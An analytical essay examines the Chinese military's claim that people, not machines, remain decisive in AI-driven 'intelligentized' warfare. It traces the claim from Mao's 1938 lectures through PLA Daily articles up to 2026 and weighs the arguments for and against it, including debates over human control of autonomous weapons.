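# "Humans remain decisive in intelligentized war": the Chinese military's argument against technological determinism

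## The claim, its origin in Mao, and the kind of war it concerns

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, expects artificial intelligence and unmanned systems to do much of the fighting in future wars. It calls this intelligentized warfare (智能化战争). Chinese military writers on the subject regularly add that people, not machines, will still decide who wins. Mao Zedong made the same claim in 1938, when the machines were Japanese aircraft, tanks and artillery.

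The general claim is that people are the decisive factor in victory or defeat in war (人是战争胜负的决定因素). Applied to AI, this means that intelligentized war is not unmanned war (智能化战争不是无人战争). The denial is blunter in Chinese because the word for "unmanned", 无人, literally means "without people".

Authors word the claim differently. On 30 March 2023, Xia Chengxiao and Zhang Hongmei wrote in PLA Daily (解放军报), the military's official newspaper, that "the main factor deciding victory or defeat in war is people, not things" (决定战争胜负的主要因素是人而不是物). The headline of an article by Chu Li in People's Daily, the party's main newspaper, on 17 September 2019 is close to the AI version of the claim. Iida Masafumi translates it as "Intelligentized Warfare Will Not Send People Away" in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (2022), a study for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies.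 Iida also summarizes a fuller statement by Wang Ronghui of the PLA's Army Academy of Armored Forces, who wrote in PLA Daily in April 2019 that humans would remain the decisive factor in intelligentized warfare however far military AI developed.

The theme has run through the PLA's public discussion of military AI from its start to the present. *共軍對智能化戰爭之認知與啟示* (2020), Hsieh Yu-lin's article in a Taiwanese air force journal on how the PLA understands intelligentized war, cites a November 2017 piece by Zhang Fengpo whose title calls for giving prominence to the human role in military intelligence. Nine years later, on 3 December 2026, the People's Daily website reprinted *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* (2026), a PLA Daily article on how skill in command can meet the challenge of algorithms. The article's answer is to reaffirm that human wisdom is irreplaceable in wartime decisions.

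PLA Daily belongs to the Central Military Commission, the party body under Xi Jinping that commands the PLA, so its editors print what the institution is willing to have its officers read, but its articles are not necessarily doctrine. Kevin Pollpeter and Amanda Kerrigan, in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021), a report for the American research organization CNA, caution that articles in the paper may not represent official policy. The Commission sets out doctrine in the strict sense in strategic guidelines and operational regulations, most of which it keeps secret. China Military Science (中国军事科学), the journal of the PLA's Academy of Military Science, prints longer and more scholarly articles, but these are not doctrine in that sense either.

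The newspaper's theory page, Military Forum, also allows complaints. On 20 June 2019 it carried Wang Ke, Bai Guangwei and Yuan Yi's *突出主要内容搞好战争设计* (2019), a confident guide to "designing" future wars. On the same page Hu Jian, who works on military exercises, complained that some of the PLA's new operational theories, borrowed from foreign wars, become distorted when troops try them in exercises. A single article therefore shows only that a view is permissible. Repetition by different authors over nine years is better evidence that the PLA wants its officers to hold that view.

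### Mao's argument of 1938

Mao set out the original argument in *On Protracted War*, a series of lectures he gave in the communist base at Yan'an in May and June 1938. Japan had launched its full-scale invasion the previous summer and taken Beijing, Shanghai and Nanjing. Some Chinese concluded that their country was bound to lose because its arms were inferior, while others hoped for a quick victory. Mao rejected both views and predicted a long war in three stages: a Japanese offensive, a stalemate, and a Chinese counter-offensive.

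The pessimists based their case on weapons. Mao called their view the theory that weapons decide everything (唯武器论) and objected that it was mechanical and one-sided. He wrote that weapons are an important factor in war, but people are the decisive one. He reasoned that a contest of strength is a contest of manpower and morale as well as of military and economic power, and that it takes people to wield that power.

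Mao based his reasoning on facts about the two countries. Japan had the stronger army and industry, but it was small, short of men and materials for a long war, and likely to lose foreign support by waging one. China was weak but vast, and its population could supply recruits, food, intelligence and shelter for years. The balance would shift in China's favor over time if China mobilized its population and its commanders used their opportunities well. Mao argued that material conditions limit what a commander can achieve, but that within those limits the result depends on human initiative, which he called conscious activity.

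Mao's argument suited the weaker side. An army that believed weapons alone decided wars would have had no reason to keep fighting Japan, and the communists were poorly armed even by Chinese standards. The argument gave them a strategy of delay and attrition, and it kept up morale. Mao still thought equipment mattered, and said in the same lectures that China could not drive the Japanese back across the Yalu River without modernizing its army. The war's outcome did not settle whether people or weapons were decisive, because Japan held out in China until 1945 and then surrendered to a coalition that included the United States, with its fleets, bombers and atomic weapons.

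The idea survives in the theory of people's war, which holds that a force wins by mobilizing the whole population and by fighting in ways that keep the enemy from using its strengths. Xia and Zhang wrote about the theory in PLA Daily in 2023, after the party's 2022 congress called for developing the strategy and tactics of people's war. They write that people's war loses its foundation without broad popular participation. They advise commanders to fight with whatever weapons they have, choose the time and place, and avoid being drawn into the enemy's kind of war. They say an army with inferior equipment beats a better-equipped one through flexible tactics like these.

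They then add that an army should follow the same rule even when it holds the advantage, which Mao had less reason to say. Mao used the claim in 1938 to explain why a weak army could still win, but in 2023 they also use it to tell a well-equipped army not to rely on its equipment.

The meaning of "people" has also changed. For Mao, and for Xia and Zhang, it includes both the general population and its leaders. In the writing on AI it mostly means commanders. The December 2026 article in PLA Daily credits human wisdom with understanding complex situations, judging values and bearing ultimate responsibility, which fits an officer at a headquarters far better than a peasant militia. Jia Yushu, a scholar at the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, raises this difficulty in *现代化战争中的人和装备* (2020), on people and equipment in modern war. Jia grants that the formula "people are the decisive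 factor" may be sound as abstract philosophy, but argues that it invites ridicule as a statement about actual wars until somebody specifies which people it refers to, and that too many Chinese writers treat it as sacred dogma. A mobilized population might well decide a long war of resistance but make no difference to a missile exchange that ends in days.

### Mechanized, informatized and intelligentized war

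PLA theorists divide the history of war into stages according to the dominant technology. Wang and colleagues list four so far: wars of cold weapons such as swords and spears, wars of firearms, mechanized war and informatized war. The last two matter most for current planning. Iida takes the distinction between them from the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, an Academy of Military Science textbook that treats materials, energy and information as the three essentials of war. An army wins a mechanized war by using materials and energy to destroy men and equipment. It wins an informatized war through superior information, which lets its services fight jointly and paralyse the enemy's command system, for example by cyberattack.

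The next form of war is intelligentized war, which Li Shijiang and colleagues at the PLA's National Defense University, quoted by Iida, define as a "form of warfare that is supported primarily by AI technologies and methods". Xi Jinping gave the idea political authority on 18 October 2017, when he called for faster development of military intelligentization in his report to the party's 19th congress, which Pollpeter and Kerrigan also cite. The government's 2015 defence white paper mentioned only war's accelerating evolution towards informatization, while the 2019 white paper added that intelligentized warfare was "on the horizon".

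The stages overlap in practice. At the congress where Xi made his call, the party set 2020 as the date for basically completing mechanization, so the PLA began the newest stage before it had finished an earlier one. In *中國軍事智能化的發展與挑戰* (2024), a Taiwanese study of China's military intelligentization, Wen-Chung Chai and Pei-Shiue Hsieh describe a policy of developing all three together. Hu Jian pointed out in 2019 that the PLA had never fought even a typical mechanized war. Its writers look to other countries' wars for evidence of what is coming. In July 2021, contributors to PLA Daily drew on the fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh, where Azerbaijan sent reconnaissance, strike and suicide drones against Armenian air defences and ground troops.

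An early description of such a war, in PLA Daily in February 2020, contrasts informatized operations, which have people "in the loop", with intelligentized operations, which have data in the loop. The loop is the OODA loop, the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that a force repeats in combat. Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng's *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革* (2026) explains in more detail how intelligentized war changes the way armies think. They write that commanders in older wars pieced together a picture from scraps of information sent up the chain of command, whereas commanders now have too much information. Algorithms sift it in seconds or milliseconds and assemble a picture of the battlefield that no human brain could produce alone. They might, for instance, identify an opposing commander's habits from a mass of intercepted communications. Soldiers, drones and command posts all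 assess the situation and share what they find, so the system keeps working if the enemy destroys a headquarters. Because time is short, the commander picks a plan that is good enough given the odds instead of looking for the best one.

Zhang and Meng sum up the division of labour as "people judge quality, machines judge quantity" (人脑定性、机器定量). People keep strategic judgement, the weighing of values and creative thinking. This is a much smaller share of the work than a human staff does today, so the claim that people remain decisive in such a war implies that their share matters more than the larger one done by machines.

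Chinese authors disagree about whether intelligentized war is a new stage of war. Hsieh reports that the PLA regards it as the fifth generation of warfare. In 2019 Wang and colleagues saw war moving towards an advanced stage of informatized war with more and more intelligent features. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong, two civilian scholars of international relations in Beijing, reach a similar view in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* (2020), which analyses AI's effect on the form of war. They describe AI as a tool that processes data by explicit rules. In their view, it makes individual units more capable, networks less centralized and the decision cycle faster, but the result is still informatized war with intelligent units.

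Iida suggests that the dispute over whether intelligentized war breaks with earlier war depends partly on how far and how fast each author expects AI to advance. Those who think AI will remain an aid to human intelligence see continuity, while a prediction that AI will soon replace or surpass human intelligence points to a break. This matters for the claim about people because Mao's principle is easy to apply if AI remains an aid and hardest to defend if AI replaces or surpasses human intelligence.

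### Strong and weak technological determinism

Strong technological determinism is the view that the side with better technology wins. The weak form is the view that new technology forces changes in how wars are fought, whoever wins them. The weak form can be true even if the strong form is false. Machine guns and artillery drove both sides into trenches in 1914, but no one could have predicted the winner from that alone.

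PLA theorists accept the weak form and can cite Marxist authority for it. PLA Daily's *把握军事智能化发展时与势* (2026), an article on the timing and direction of military intelligentization that People's Daily's website reprinted on 24 October, opens with a line from Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator. Engels wrote that once technical advances are put to military use, they almost forcibly change and even revolutionize how armies fight, often against the will of commanders. The article then turns directly to AI.

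Others argue the same point at length, which is stronger evidence than an opening quotation alone. Wang and colleagues distinguish forms of war by their equipment technology, the organization of forces, and the way forces operate. They call a qualitative change in equipment technology "fundamental and decisive" (根本性、决定性的) and changes in the other two derivative. Colonel Liu Xiaoguang's *The New Evolution of Warfare* (2023), written for a Hungarian military journal, starts from the premise that the move to intelligent warfare is inevitable. Iida read widely in PLA publications and found nobody who expected AI to have only a minor effect.

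Chinese military writers reject the strong form of technological determinism. PLA Daily's *军规先于算法* ("Military rules come before algorithms", 2026) argues that a technical advantage does not automatically become fighting capability. It says that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons did not change war by technology alone, but through organization, tactics and command. Zhang Xicheng's *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先* (2026), on racing for the lead in intelligentization, insists that the PLA must prepare for this kind of war, but warns that the most advanced equipment is a mere technological ornament if data do not flow and trained people are lacking. These points are sensible, but they do not establish that humans remain decisive. Even if technology is not enough without good organization, it may still decide a war between two well-organized armies.

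The view that technology dictates the method of fighting is consistent with the view that people decide the result, and PLA Daily ran both on the same page. Beside Xia and Zhang's article on people's war, the editors placed a longer piece by Peng Hai, Liu Xiaoliang and Zhang Fulin, who argue that information and AI technology are forcing a move to a new way of fighting. Under it, units group themselves and choose tasks from a network within the commander's intent. The three also expect software to replace large human staffs.

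Not everyone keeps to that line. Zhang also calls algorithms the "key to victory". Li Fenglei, a researcher at the state missile maker China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, goes further. In an article that Iida summarizes, Li predicts "machine-led warfare" in which people withdraw to the rear and superior algorithms determine who wins. Li still expects people to set strategy and command campaigns, but the claim about algorithms is the strong form of technological determinism, or very close to it.

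## The arguments that people decide wars, and the objections to them

Chinese military writers give at least six reasons for believing that people decide wars. The reasons support different conclusions, because "decisive" has four senses in this writing:

- Origin: people make the machines and set their purposes.
- Explanation: differences between people, such as better commanders or stronger resolve, explain why one side wins.
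- Authority: a person takes the decision to use force.
- Responsibility: a person answers for the use of force.

Mao's formula is that people decide victory or defeat, so "decide" has to mean that people are the explanation for the outcome. The other three senses can apply to the losing army too, since both armies can have human engineers, human commanders and officers who answer for their orders.

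People could also remain decisive in one sense but not in another. In May 2020 a writer in PLA Daily warned that human supervision of military AI might weaken greatly or disappear, from tactics up to strategy. People would then have lost their authority over the use of force, but they would still have built the machines, and the side with the better engineers might still win.

Jia Yushu complains that the formula has hardened into dogma, after asking which people it refers to. Jia considers those who operate, develop and own weapons. In Jia's account, operators decided wars in the age of swords and spears, because no weapon was all-powerful and the result depended on the fighter's skill. Mechanization made it hard to maintain that operators decide wars, and they are the first people AI replaces. Developers matter more with each generation of weapons, but they do not fight. Owners have the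 best claim to deciding wars, because they can raise an army and start one. But both sides have owners and only one side wins, so Jia concludes that no owner decides the result alone, and that it depends in the end on each side's equipment.

That last step would equally show that equipment alone doesn't decide the result, since both sides have equipment too. Only a difference between the sides can explain a victory, and that difference could be in leadership as easily as in weapons. Still, it is fair for Jia to demand that anyone who says people decide wars specify which people, and how the winner's differed from the loser's.

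### Machines need human design and management

The simplest argument is that people must invent, design, produce and manage even the most advanced weapons, so AI weapons will always depend on people. Pollpeter and Kerrigan find it in articles by Shi Xiaogang, by He Lei, and by Yang Wang and Zuo Wentao. Ma Rongsheng made a more philosophical version of it in PLA Daily on 4 July 2019. Ma expects "war between machines" largely to replace war between people, but denies that this shrinks the human role. Ma argues that part of what people used to do is now built into the weapons, with intelligent weapons extending the brain as earlier ones extended the limbs.

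People create every weapon, including the crossbow, and they do so on both sides, so this argument cannot explain why one side wins. It shows only that people are decisive in the sense that weapons originate with them. The argument is also compatible with widespread automation, since He Lei's own article says that autonomous systems will replace people everywhere they can.

Jia agrees with Ma about where weapons come from but reaches the opposite conclusion about what decides wars. Jia argues that weapons contain the accumulated intelligence of everyone who contributed to the science behind them, which is more than any one soldier can bring. Jia's example is Guan Yu, a third-century general who carries an enormous blade in legend. Nobody else could handle the blade as well, but Guan Yu would have traded it for a machine gun.

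A defender could reply that some countries have better engineers, who build better AI. People would then be decisive in the sense that differences between them explain who wins. But those people would be engineers rather than soldiers, and they would win the war by giving their side better technology, as a strong technological determinist would predict.

### War is a conflict between human wills

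Another argument is that wars are political conflicts between people, and one side wins by changing what people on the other side are willing to do. Destroying an enemy's drones achieves nothing politically unless someone on the other side then gives in. Pollpeter and Kerrigan attribute this view to Ma and to Li Dapeng, who wrote in China Youth Daily in 2019. Li concludes that manipulating human perceptions will be the most effective way to win an intelligentized war.

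The premise is sound, but it concerns what a war is fought over, which may not be what settles it. Armenia's leaders chose to accept a ceasefire in November 2020, but Azerbaijan's drones had done a great deal to leave them without a better option.

Countries differ in their will to fight, and some keep fighting after losses that would make others stop. The argument therefore helps explain how wars turn out, though mostly long ones like Mao's. Li's conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the claim that people are decisive, because if AI can fabricate images, falsify data and wear down morale, an enemy can use it to attack human will as well.

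### Command is an art that machines lack

This argument carries most of the weight in recent articles. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Winning takes judgement, invention and surprise as well as calculation.
2. Machines can calculate, but they cannot judge or invent.
3. So the quality of a side's human commanders makes the difference.

If both premises hold, people are decisive in the sense that they explain the outcome. PLA Daily's article of 3 December 2026 divides abilities between people and algorithms in this way, leaving fast computation, pattern recognition and the processing of large amounts of information to algorithms.

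*Intelligent Warfare Will Not Let People Walk Away* (智能化战争不会让人走开), an article from October 2019, also divides war into a science, at which machines are better, and an art, at which people are better. It cites the PLA's own history, arguing that flexible strategy and tactics let the PLA beat stronger enemies and that intelligent machines can neither imitate nor create them.

It is unclear who wrote the article. Pollpeter and Kerrigan name the author as Li Xu in one note and as Xu in later ones. They cite the article from the website of Qiushi, the party's theoretical journal, which also carried Ma's article on the day PLA Daily printed it. The cited article's headline is very close to that of Chu Li's article in People's Daily a month earlier, so Qiushi may have reprinted Chu Li's article.

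Zhang Xuehui gives an example on the same newspaper page as Ma. In 1950 the Chinese staff officer Lei Yingfu and colleagues predicted that American forces would land at Inchon, behind the North Korean army. They analysed the movement of forces and also considered General Douglas MacArthur's taste for risk. Zhang doubts that a computer simulation alone would have reached the same answer.

The example is weaker now than it was in 2019, because the AI that Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng described in PLA Daily on 24 November 2026 would profile an opposing commander, much as Lei profiled MacArthur.

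#### The objection from AlphaGo

Li Minghai, who is at the PLA's National Defense University according to the Washington Times (2019), disputed the second premise in PLA Daily in January 2019. Li cited as evidence the 2016 match in which Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go. The game has too many possible positions for a computer to search them all, and strong players had long relied on intuition. Li inferred that deep neural networks can improve themselves and make strategic decisions, so they will take people "out of the loop". Li expects people to end up supporting machines' decisions, the reverse of their current roles.

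Go is a poor model of war because both players see the whole board, the rules never change, the score shows who won, and a program can play millions of practice games. A commander has incomplete information and an enemy who lies, and nobody can replay the war. The match therefore shows that machines can master one kind of strategy, so strategy as such is not beyond them, but it does not show that they can command an army. Li may not have thought that machines would make people unnecessary either, since Pollpeter and Kerrigan also cite the same article for the view that machines cannot replace human ingenuity.

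Zhang and Meng's article is a stronger objection to the premise because it keeps the commander. It describes a system that stores data from past wars, exercises and peacetime operations, and lets any commander draw on that data through a large AI model. Zhang and Meng write that this changes command art from the sudden insight of a few military geniuses into a "system resource" (系统资源) that accumulates and improves. A commander might give the machine a first intuition and receive the opposite advice, or a plan that no commander had considered. They conclude that the advantage will go to the side with the more advanced and adaptable system for understanding the battlefield, rather than the side with more experience.

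Zhang and Meng still reserve creative thinking for people, and they say new ideas come from the exchange between commander and machine. But if both armies have able officers and only one has a good system, the system explains the result. Other PLA Daily writers had already given less weight to experience. In May 2021, one called decisions based only on a commander's experience "dull and slow" (愚钝迟缓).

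#### The premise in late 2026

Chen Feng, a columnist for the Chinese news site Guancha, defended the strongest form of the premise in July 2026. Chen argues that AI is backward-looking, and that its training data set an upper limit on it that is below human inventiveness.

This argument was already out of date when Chen made it, because machines can invent. AlphaGo improved by playing against itself and surprised professionals with moves they would not have made. As of late 2026, AI systems have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and could not have copied the answers from their training data.

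It is easier to defend the narrower premise that people judge better than machines when data are scarce, aims conflict and the enemy is trying to deceive. A machine can try many ideas for a proof and keep the one that works, because a mathematician can check the result, but a battle plan gets only one trial. PLA Daily's article of 5 November 2026 on uncertainty in command adds that AI has embedded uncertainty, in a less visible form, in every link of the chain of command rather than removing it. The premise may well be true, although human commanders also make bad mistakes in these conditions. But it depends on what AI can do at present, so it cannot support a claim that is meant to hold however far AI develops.

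The PLA has staged something like a test, though a very weak one. Liu Zhucheng and He Lijun reported in PLA Daily in August 2026 that soldiers in the 77th Group Army had joked about whether a company would still need a commander if AI could do the job. Their company's party branch responded with a role-play in which an AI system played one commander and the political instructor, surnamed Lin, played the other. On an imagined forced march through mountains, exhausted soldiers asked for ten minutes' rest. The AI read their physiological data, found that they had not reached their limits, and ordered them on. Lin let them rest for a few minutes and told them a story of Chinese troops' heroism in the Korean War.

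The soldiers preferred Lin. But under the rules, the AI had to follow a preset algorithm, which a programmer could have written to take morale into account. The soldiers did not actually march, so the exercise could not show which order would have brought more of them to the objective on time.

### People find the weak points of enemy AI

The 2019 article on Qiushi's website also argues that every weapon has an "Achilles heel" and that it takes human ingenuity to find it. Ma writes that intelligentized forces are vulnerable because they depend on algorithms and networks. If an enemy attacks or takes control of these, an advantage can become a disadvantage. Ma wants the PLA to develop "counter-AI technology" (反人工智能技术) for this purpose. The PLA Daily article of May 2020 adds that algorithms trained on big data are still vulnerable to poisoned data.

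This is a better argument than the one from design because it describes how human skill could change the result. Zhang Xuehui's history of the Chinese civil war contains a good precedent. The Nationalists' 74th Division had American equipment and was among their best units. The communist general Su Yu saw that its heavy weapons would be a burden on the narrow mountain roads of Shandong. When communist forces drove the division back to Menglianggu in 1947, it had to leave its heavy guns at the foot of the hills.

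Machines can look for weak points too, and AI is already good at finding flaws in software. In April 2021 a writer in PLA Daily predicted that deception with false data would spread from people to machines, with each side's systems trying to mislead the other's. The writer also described how the Allies hid their plan to land in Normandy in 1944. They sent twice as many reconnaissance aircraft to the Calais area as to Normandy, and dropped twice the tonnage of bombs there. The false data deceived Erwin Rommel, one of Germany's ablest generals. People are also vulnerable to false data, so AI's weakness against it is not by itself a human advantage.

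The argument also concedes a good deal. If disabling the enemy's AI wins the war, then AI is what the enemy's strength depended on.

### Belief and courage let a weaker side win

Ma argues that intelligent weapons cannot replace fighting spirit, and quotes Engels's remark that guns do not move by themselves and need brave hearts to use them. Ma writes that political conviction, heroism and daring, together with superior stratagems and flexible tactics, assure victory against an equal force and give a weaker force the "possibility" of beating a stronger one.

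The conclusion is modest, and the list mixes courage with skill. Zhang Xuehui's account of the fighting around Yan'an in 1947 suggests that skill accounted for much of the communist victory there. About 250,000 Nationalist troops attacked a communist field force of some 17,000, supported by three local brigades. The communists won by giving up their capital, drawing the enemy into the hills, and waiting until it was tired and short of food. This took nerve, but it also depended on the terrain and the support of the population.

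Jia dismisses the belief that will wins wars as a relic of primitive thinking that shows contempt for human life. Jia writes that will could not fully decide a war even in the age of swords, and that acting as if it could is like throwing eggs at rocks. Ma's own forecast that machines will fight mostly against machines also poses a problem for this belief, because drones don't need courage and fewer soldiers would be in a position to show it.

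The courage to stand by one's own judgment would still matter. Hu Jianxin, also writing on that page in July 2019, retells how the Soviet general Konstantin Rokossovsky proposed a two-pronged attack in Belarus in May 1944. Stalin rejected it and twice sent him out of the room to think again, but Rokossovsky would not give way, and the plan succeeded. An officer who doubts a machine's high-confidence recommendation may need the same stubbornness. Hu adds that a commander's confidence must rest on reliable intelligence and accurate calculation, because without them it is only obstinacy and leads to defeat. AI would supply much of that intelligence and calculation.

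### Only a person can bear responsibility

The last of the six arguments is moral: a person must decide on the use of force because somebody must answer for it and a machine cannot. PLA Daily's article of 3 December 2026 lists ultimate responsibility among the things that belong to people, and the soldiers in the role-play agreed that a machine would never step forward to accept it. Yang Wang and Zuo Wentao call human control of AI a requirement of the ethics of war. The 2019 article on Qiushi's website describes complete autonomy for machines as a disaster for humanity.

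These are good reasons for keeping people in charge, and they support the claim that people are decisive in the senses of authority and responsibility. But they do not settle what determines victory. An army could require a human decision in every attack and still lose to an enemy that did not require one. The May 2020 article describes the resulting pressure as a prisoner's dilemma in which the technology is risky but no great power dares to fall behind its rivals.

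These writers offer no evidence that responsibility makes an army fight better, though it plausibly does, because an officer who will answer for a strike checks the machine's advice more carefully. They also acknowledge that responsibility is hard to assign. Pollpeter and Kerrigan report that Chinese authors give two reasons: many people build and use an autonomous weapon, and such weapons vary in how autonomous they are. Jia's question about which people applies here too.

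### Technology works through organization

The best version of the claim is that technology needs organization, tactics and command to take effect, as PLA Daily argued on 1 October 2026. This version does not depend on anything mysterious in human nature. Yang Wang and Zuo Wentao made a similar point in 2020, when they wrote that technology never automatically becomes a tactic for defeating the enemy.

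Differences in how armies use the same technology can explain a victory. In May 1940 France and its allies had more tanks than Germany, and some of the French models had thicker armour and heavier guns. But the Germans concentrated their tanks in armoured divisions, gave them radios and sent them through a weak point in the French line. This difference in use explains much of the result.

That reasoning works best when the two sides have roughly equal technology, and organization may not make up for a large gap. Some of the non-technological factors that decide wars are also not human. RSIS's *Myth of the “Game-Changer” Weapon* (2018), a commentary from a Singaporean school of international studies, notes that Germany lost the Second World War despite having the first operational jet fighter. It attributes victory to tactics, training, leadership and morale, but also to geography, logistics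 and luck.

AI raises a harder problem, because it can take over some of the organizing. Tanks could not help generals decide how to use them, but the system that Zhang and Meng describe would compare plans, estimate their chances of success and suggest new ones. If it works, an army's better tactics could come from its better technology, so they would no longer show that people had made the difference.

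## What human control means when machines do the fighting

The claim that people remain decisive lets the PLA build unmanned forces while assuring its officers, and the party they answer to, that commanders will stay in charge. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles by keyword for this assurance. The number of articles that described a human commander as having the final say over AI-enabled operations, or responsibility for them, rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. AI coverage as a whole grew somewhat more slowly, from 967 articles to 2,513.

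On 30 July 2026 Xi told a Politburo study session that the military should make more use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and gradually build an "intelligent military system", according to Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026). In the same speech he called for the party's absolute leadership over the armed forces. The party exercises that leadership through officers, whom it can appoint, promote and purge, so a theory that replaced commanders with machines would be awkward for it. Xinhua reports no remark from Xi about which decisions machines may take, and the military writers who have tried to answer that question disagree.

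### "Humans plan and AI executes"

On 31 December 2024, PLA Daily favoured a model in which "humans plan and AI executes", according to *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield*, a South China Morning Post report reprinted by the Malaysian newspaper The Star. In this model, commanders devise the strategy and tactics, machines carry them out, and people keep some oversight.

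The article gives accountability and creativity as reasons for human control. It adds that AI is a black box whose reasoning nobody can fully see, so a human who makes the final decision guards against its errors. This last reason is weaker than it looks, because although a commander can always reject the system's advice, knowing when to do so requires some independent information, such as a scout's report or a second sensor. Opacity is a better reason to test the system hard and keep other sources of information than to expect a human's final approval to catch mistakes.

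The article also says that even autonomous missile defences typically rely on human operators for final decisions. Many do, but missile defence is a weak example of human control. A missile skimming the sea may leave a warship's crew only seconds to respond, so once the crew has switched an American Phalanx gun to automatic, the gun can detect, track and fire at incoming missiles without further approval.

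The first half of the formula is also hard to maintain, because AI now does some of the planning. In August 2026 China unveiled an "intelligent strike planning system" for mass air strikes. According to Semafor's *China’s military unveils AI system for coordinating air strikes* (2026), the system helps commanders and pilots rank targets and allocate resources. The formula is nearly reversed when a pilot flies a mission that software helped plan.

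Later that month Bloomberg reported on two articles in China Military Science. According to a summary of the report by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, wrote that algorithms should produce the best plans and that AI should automate decisions in real time. In the other article, scholars from Zhu's university and the National University of Defense Technology were more cautious and wanted algorithms to help commanders process information and develop plans.

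InternetUA does not specify which decisions Zhu would automate. Zhu may mean only decisions to fire at incoming missiles, which navies have automated for decades. If Zhu also means decisions about where to attack and with what forces, people would do little of the planning that PLA Daily reserved for them in 2024. They would choose among the machine's plans or approve the one it recommended.

### Who decides at each level

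Chinese writers agree most about human control at the strategic level. Pollpeter and Kerrigan find that these writers expect people to decide when to start fighting, what plans to follow and when to stop. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden also agreed that human beings, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

They agree less about the tactical level, where units find and attack particular targets. According to the 2019 article on Qiushi's website, commanders "at all levels" should make decisions personally, determine when operations begin and issue the orders. Pollpeter and Kerrigan describe another article as stricter, because it would keep autonomous weapons under human control throughout the OODA loop. Their footnote mistakenly cites an essay on overseas Chinese, so it is unclear whose view this is.

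Other writers would hand control to the machines much earlier. In a 2019 military newspaper article, Wei Dong and Kai Gao have people deploy the weapons, handle targeting, assign missions and define success. The weapons then search, strike and assess the damage by themselves. In PLA Daily in January 2020, Fu Wanjuan, Yang Wenzhe and Xu Chunlei described an even more distant kind of control, in which people influence the weapons through software, data and the choice of goals.

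Pollpeter and Kerrigan list both the Qiushi article and the one by Fu and colleagues among those that call people the decisive factor. The phrase therefore covers both a commander who orders each operation and one who sets the goal and then lets the machines carry it out on their own.

Li Shihua, Zhang Zhichang and Cao Xinhu (PLA Daily, 2021) sort intelligent weapons by the instructions they require from people. "Rule-type" weapons follow set rules, "adaptive" weapons work from the commander's intent, and "deliberative" weapons adjust their own operations to fit a general concept of the battle. A commander who sets a rule has a fair idea of what the weapon will do, while one who supplies only a concept is trusting the weapon much as a general trusts a junior officer.

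The 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* may not settle the matter. The PLA's National Defense University published it, while the 2013 book of the same name came from the Academy of Military Science. China Brief's *What I Learned From the PLA’s Latest Strategy Textbook* describes the 2020 edition as a core text for senior officers, with new material on intelligentization. But *Unmasking the Devil in the Details*, from the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, cautions that the book is not a bible of Chinese strategic thinking and that its influence on PLA leaders is almost impossible to gauge.

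Mayer (2025) writes in *Codifying intelligentized warfare* that the textbook treats AI as a way to speed up centralized decisions rather than to delegate autonomy. This interpretation fits the PLA's hierarchical habits, but the evidence is thin because Mayer makes the point in one sentence and cites another scholar's article instead of a passage from the textbook.

A recent article seems to point the other way. Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng argued in PLA Daily on 12 November 2026 that the traditional command structure, which passes information up and orders down, is too slow for intelligentized war. They propose exercising control in advance, by writing rules that set when units may fight, how far their authority extends and how they cooperate. These rules would give decision-making power to many "micro decision centres" (微决策中心) that sense, judge, decide and act on their own.

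This arrangement is only partly decentralized. The people who write the rules control every machine that follows them, and machines do not interpret orders in their own way as captains and majors do. High command could gain control over the fighting while junior officers lose most of theirs. People would still be in charge, but not the commanders "at all levels" whose role the Qiushi article defended.

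### A front line without soldiers

The slogan that intelligentized war is not unmanned war is a claim about human control, not a promise to keep soldiers at the front. "Unmanned" describes where people are, which can vary separately from what they decide. A remotely piloted drone has nobody aboard, but a person fires its missiles, while a warship with a crew of hundreds may have a gun that fires automatically.

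PLA writers can therefore consistently expect machines to do most of the fighting and deny that the war is unmanned. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found that they unanimously expect AI to reduce the need for people on the battlefield. In 2018 Lu Zhisheng described unmanned systems that detect targets and attack them on their own, depending on the target's location, size and condition. But the automated command systems Lu described only advise human commanders. He Lei expects people to work out of sight, mainly as commanders and staff officers.

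Some writers want soldiers at the front. In a May 2020 PLA Daily article on the future infantry, Li Jiyong argued that a clash between two systems is still ultimately a fight between people. Li wanted infantry who could both fire missiles and fight with bayonets. Yang Kai and Gao Qinglong took a middle position in PLA Daily in July 2021. They expected manned and unmanned forces working together to remain the most effective combination for a long time, because manned forces have a better grasp of the rhythm of war and unmanned ones reduce casualties. They also expected people to do much less in the combat loop as AI improves.

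The slogan is compatible with all of these forecasts. It would be true even of a war in which a few hundred people in bunkers set goals for a million machines. It excludes only a war that nobody commands, so it puts almost no limit on what the PLA can build.

### The objection from speed

Even a commander with full authority needs time to use it. Li Shihua and colleagues gave these figures in 2021 for the length of the OODA loop:

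| War | Length of the loop |
|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1991 | about 3 days |
| Kosovo, 1999 | about 3 hours |
| Afghanistan, 2001 | 19 minutes |
| Iraq, 2003 | 10 minutes |
| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | almost real time, for drones that both find and strike |

The loop became more than 400 times shorter between 1991 and 2003. If the trend continues, a person who needs even a minute to think will be the slowest part of the system, and an army that waits for people to decide will lose to one that doesn't.

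Several PLA writers accept this conclusion, though Pollpeter and Kerrigan call them a minority. Chai Shan argued in 2019 that AI command systems will run through the loop so quickly and effectively that they will replace people. Chen Xiaonan and Cong Hanwen expect weapons with "higher-level AI" to coordinate operations, control the pace of battle and make the decisions. Dong Jianmin keeps people in the chain of command but doubts that the human brain can keep up. Li Minghai similarly predicts that people will end up supporting machines' decisions.

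Chai also calls people the decisive factor. Both statements can be true only if people can be decisive without making decisions during the fighting.
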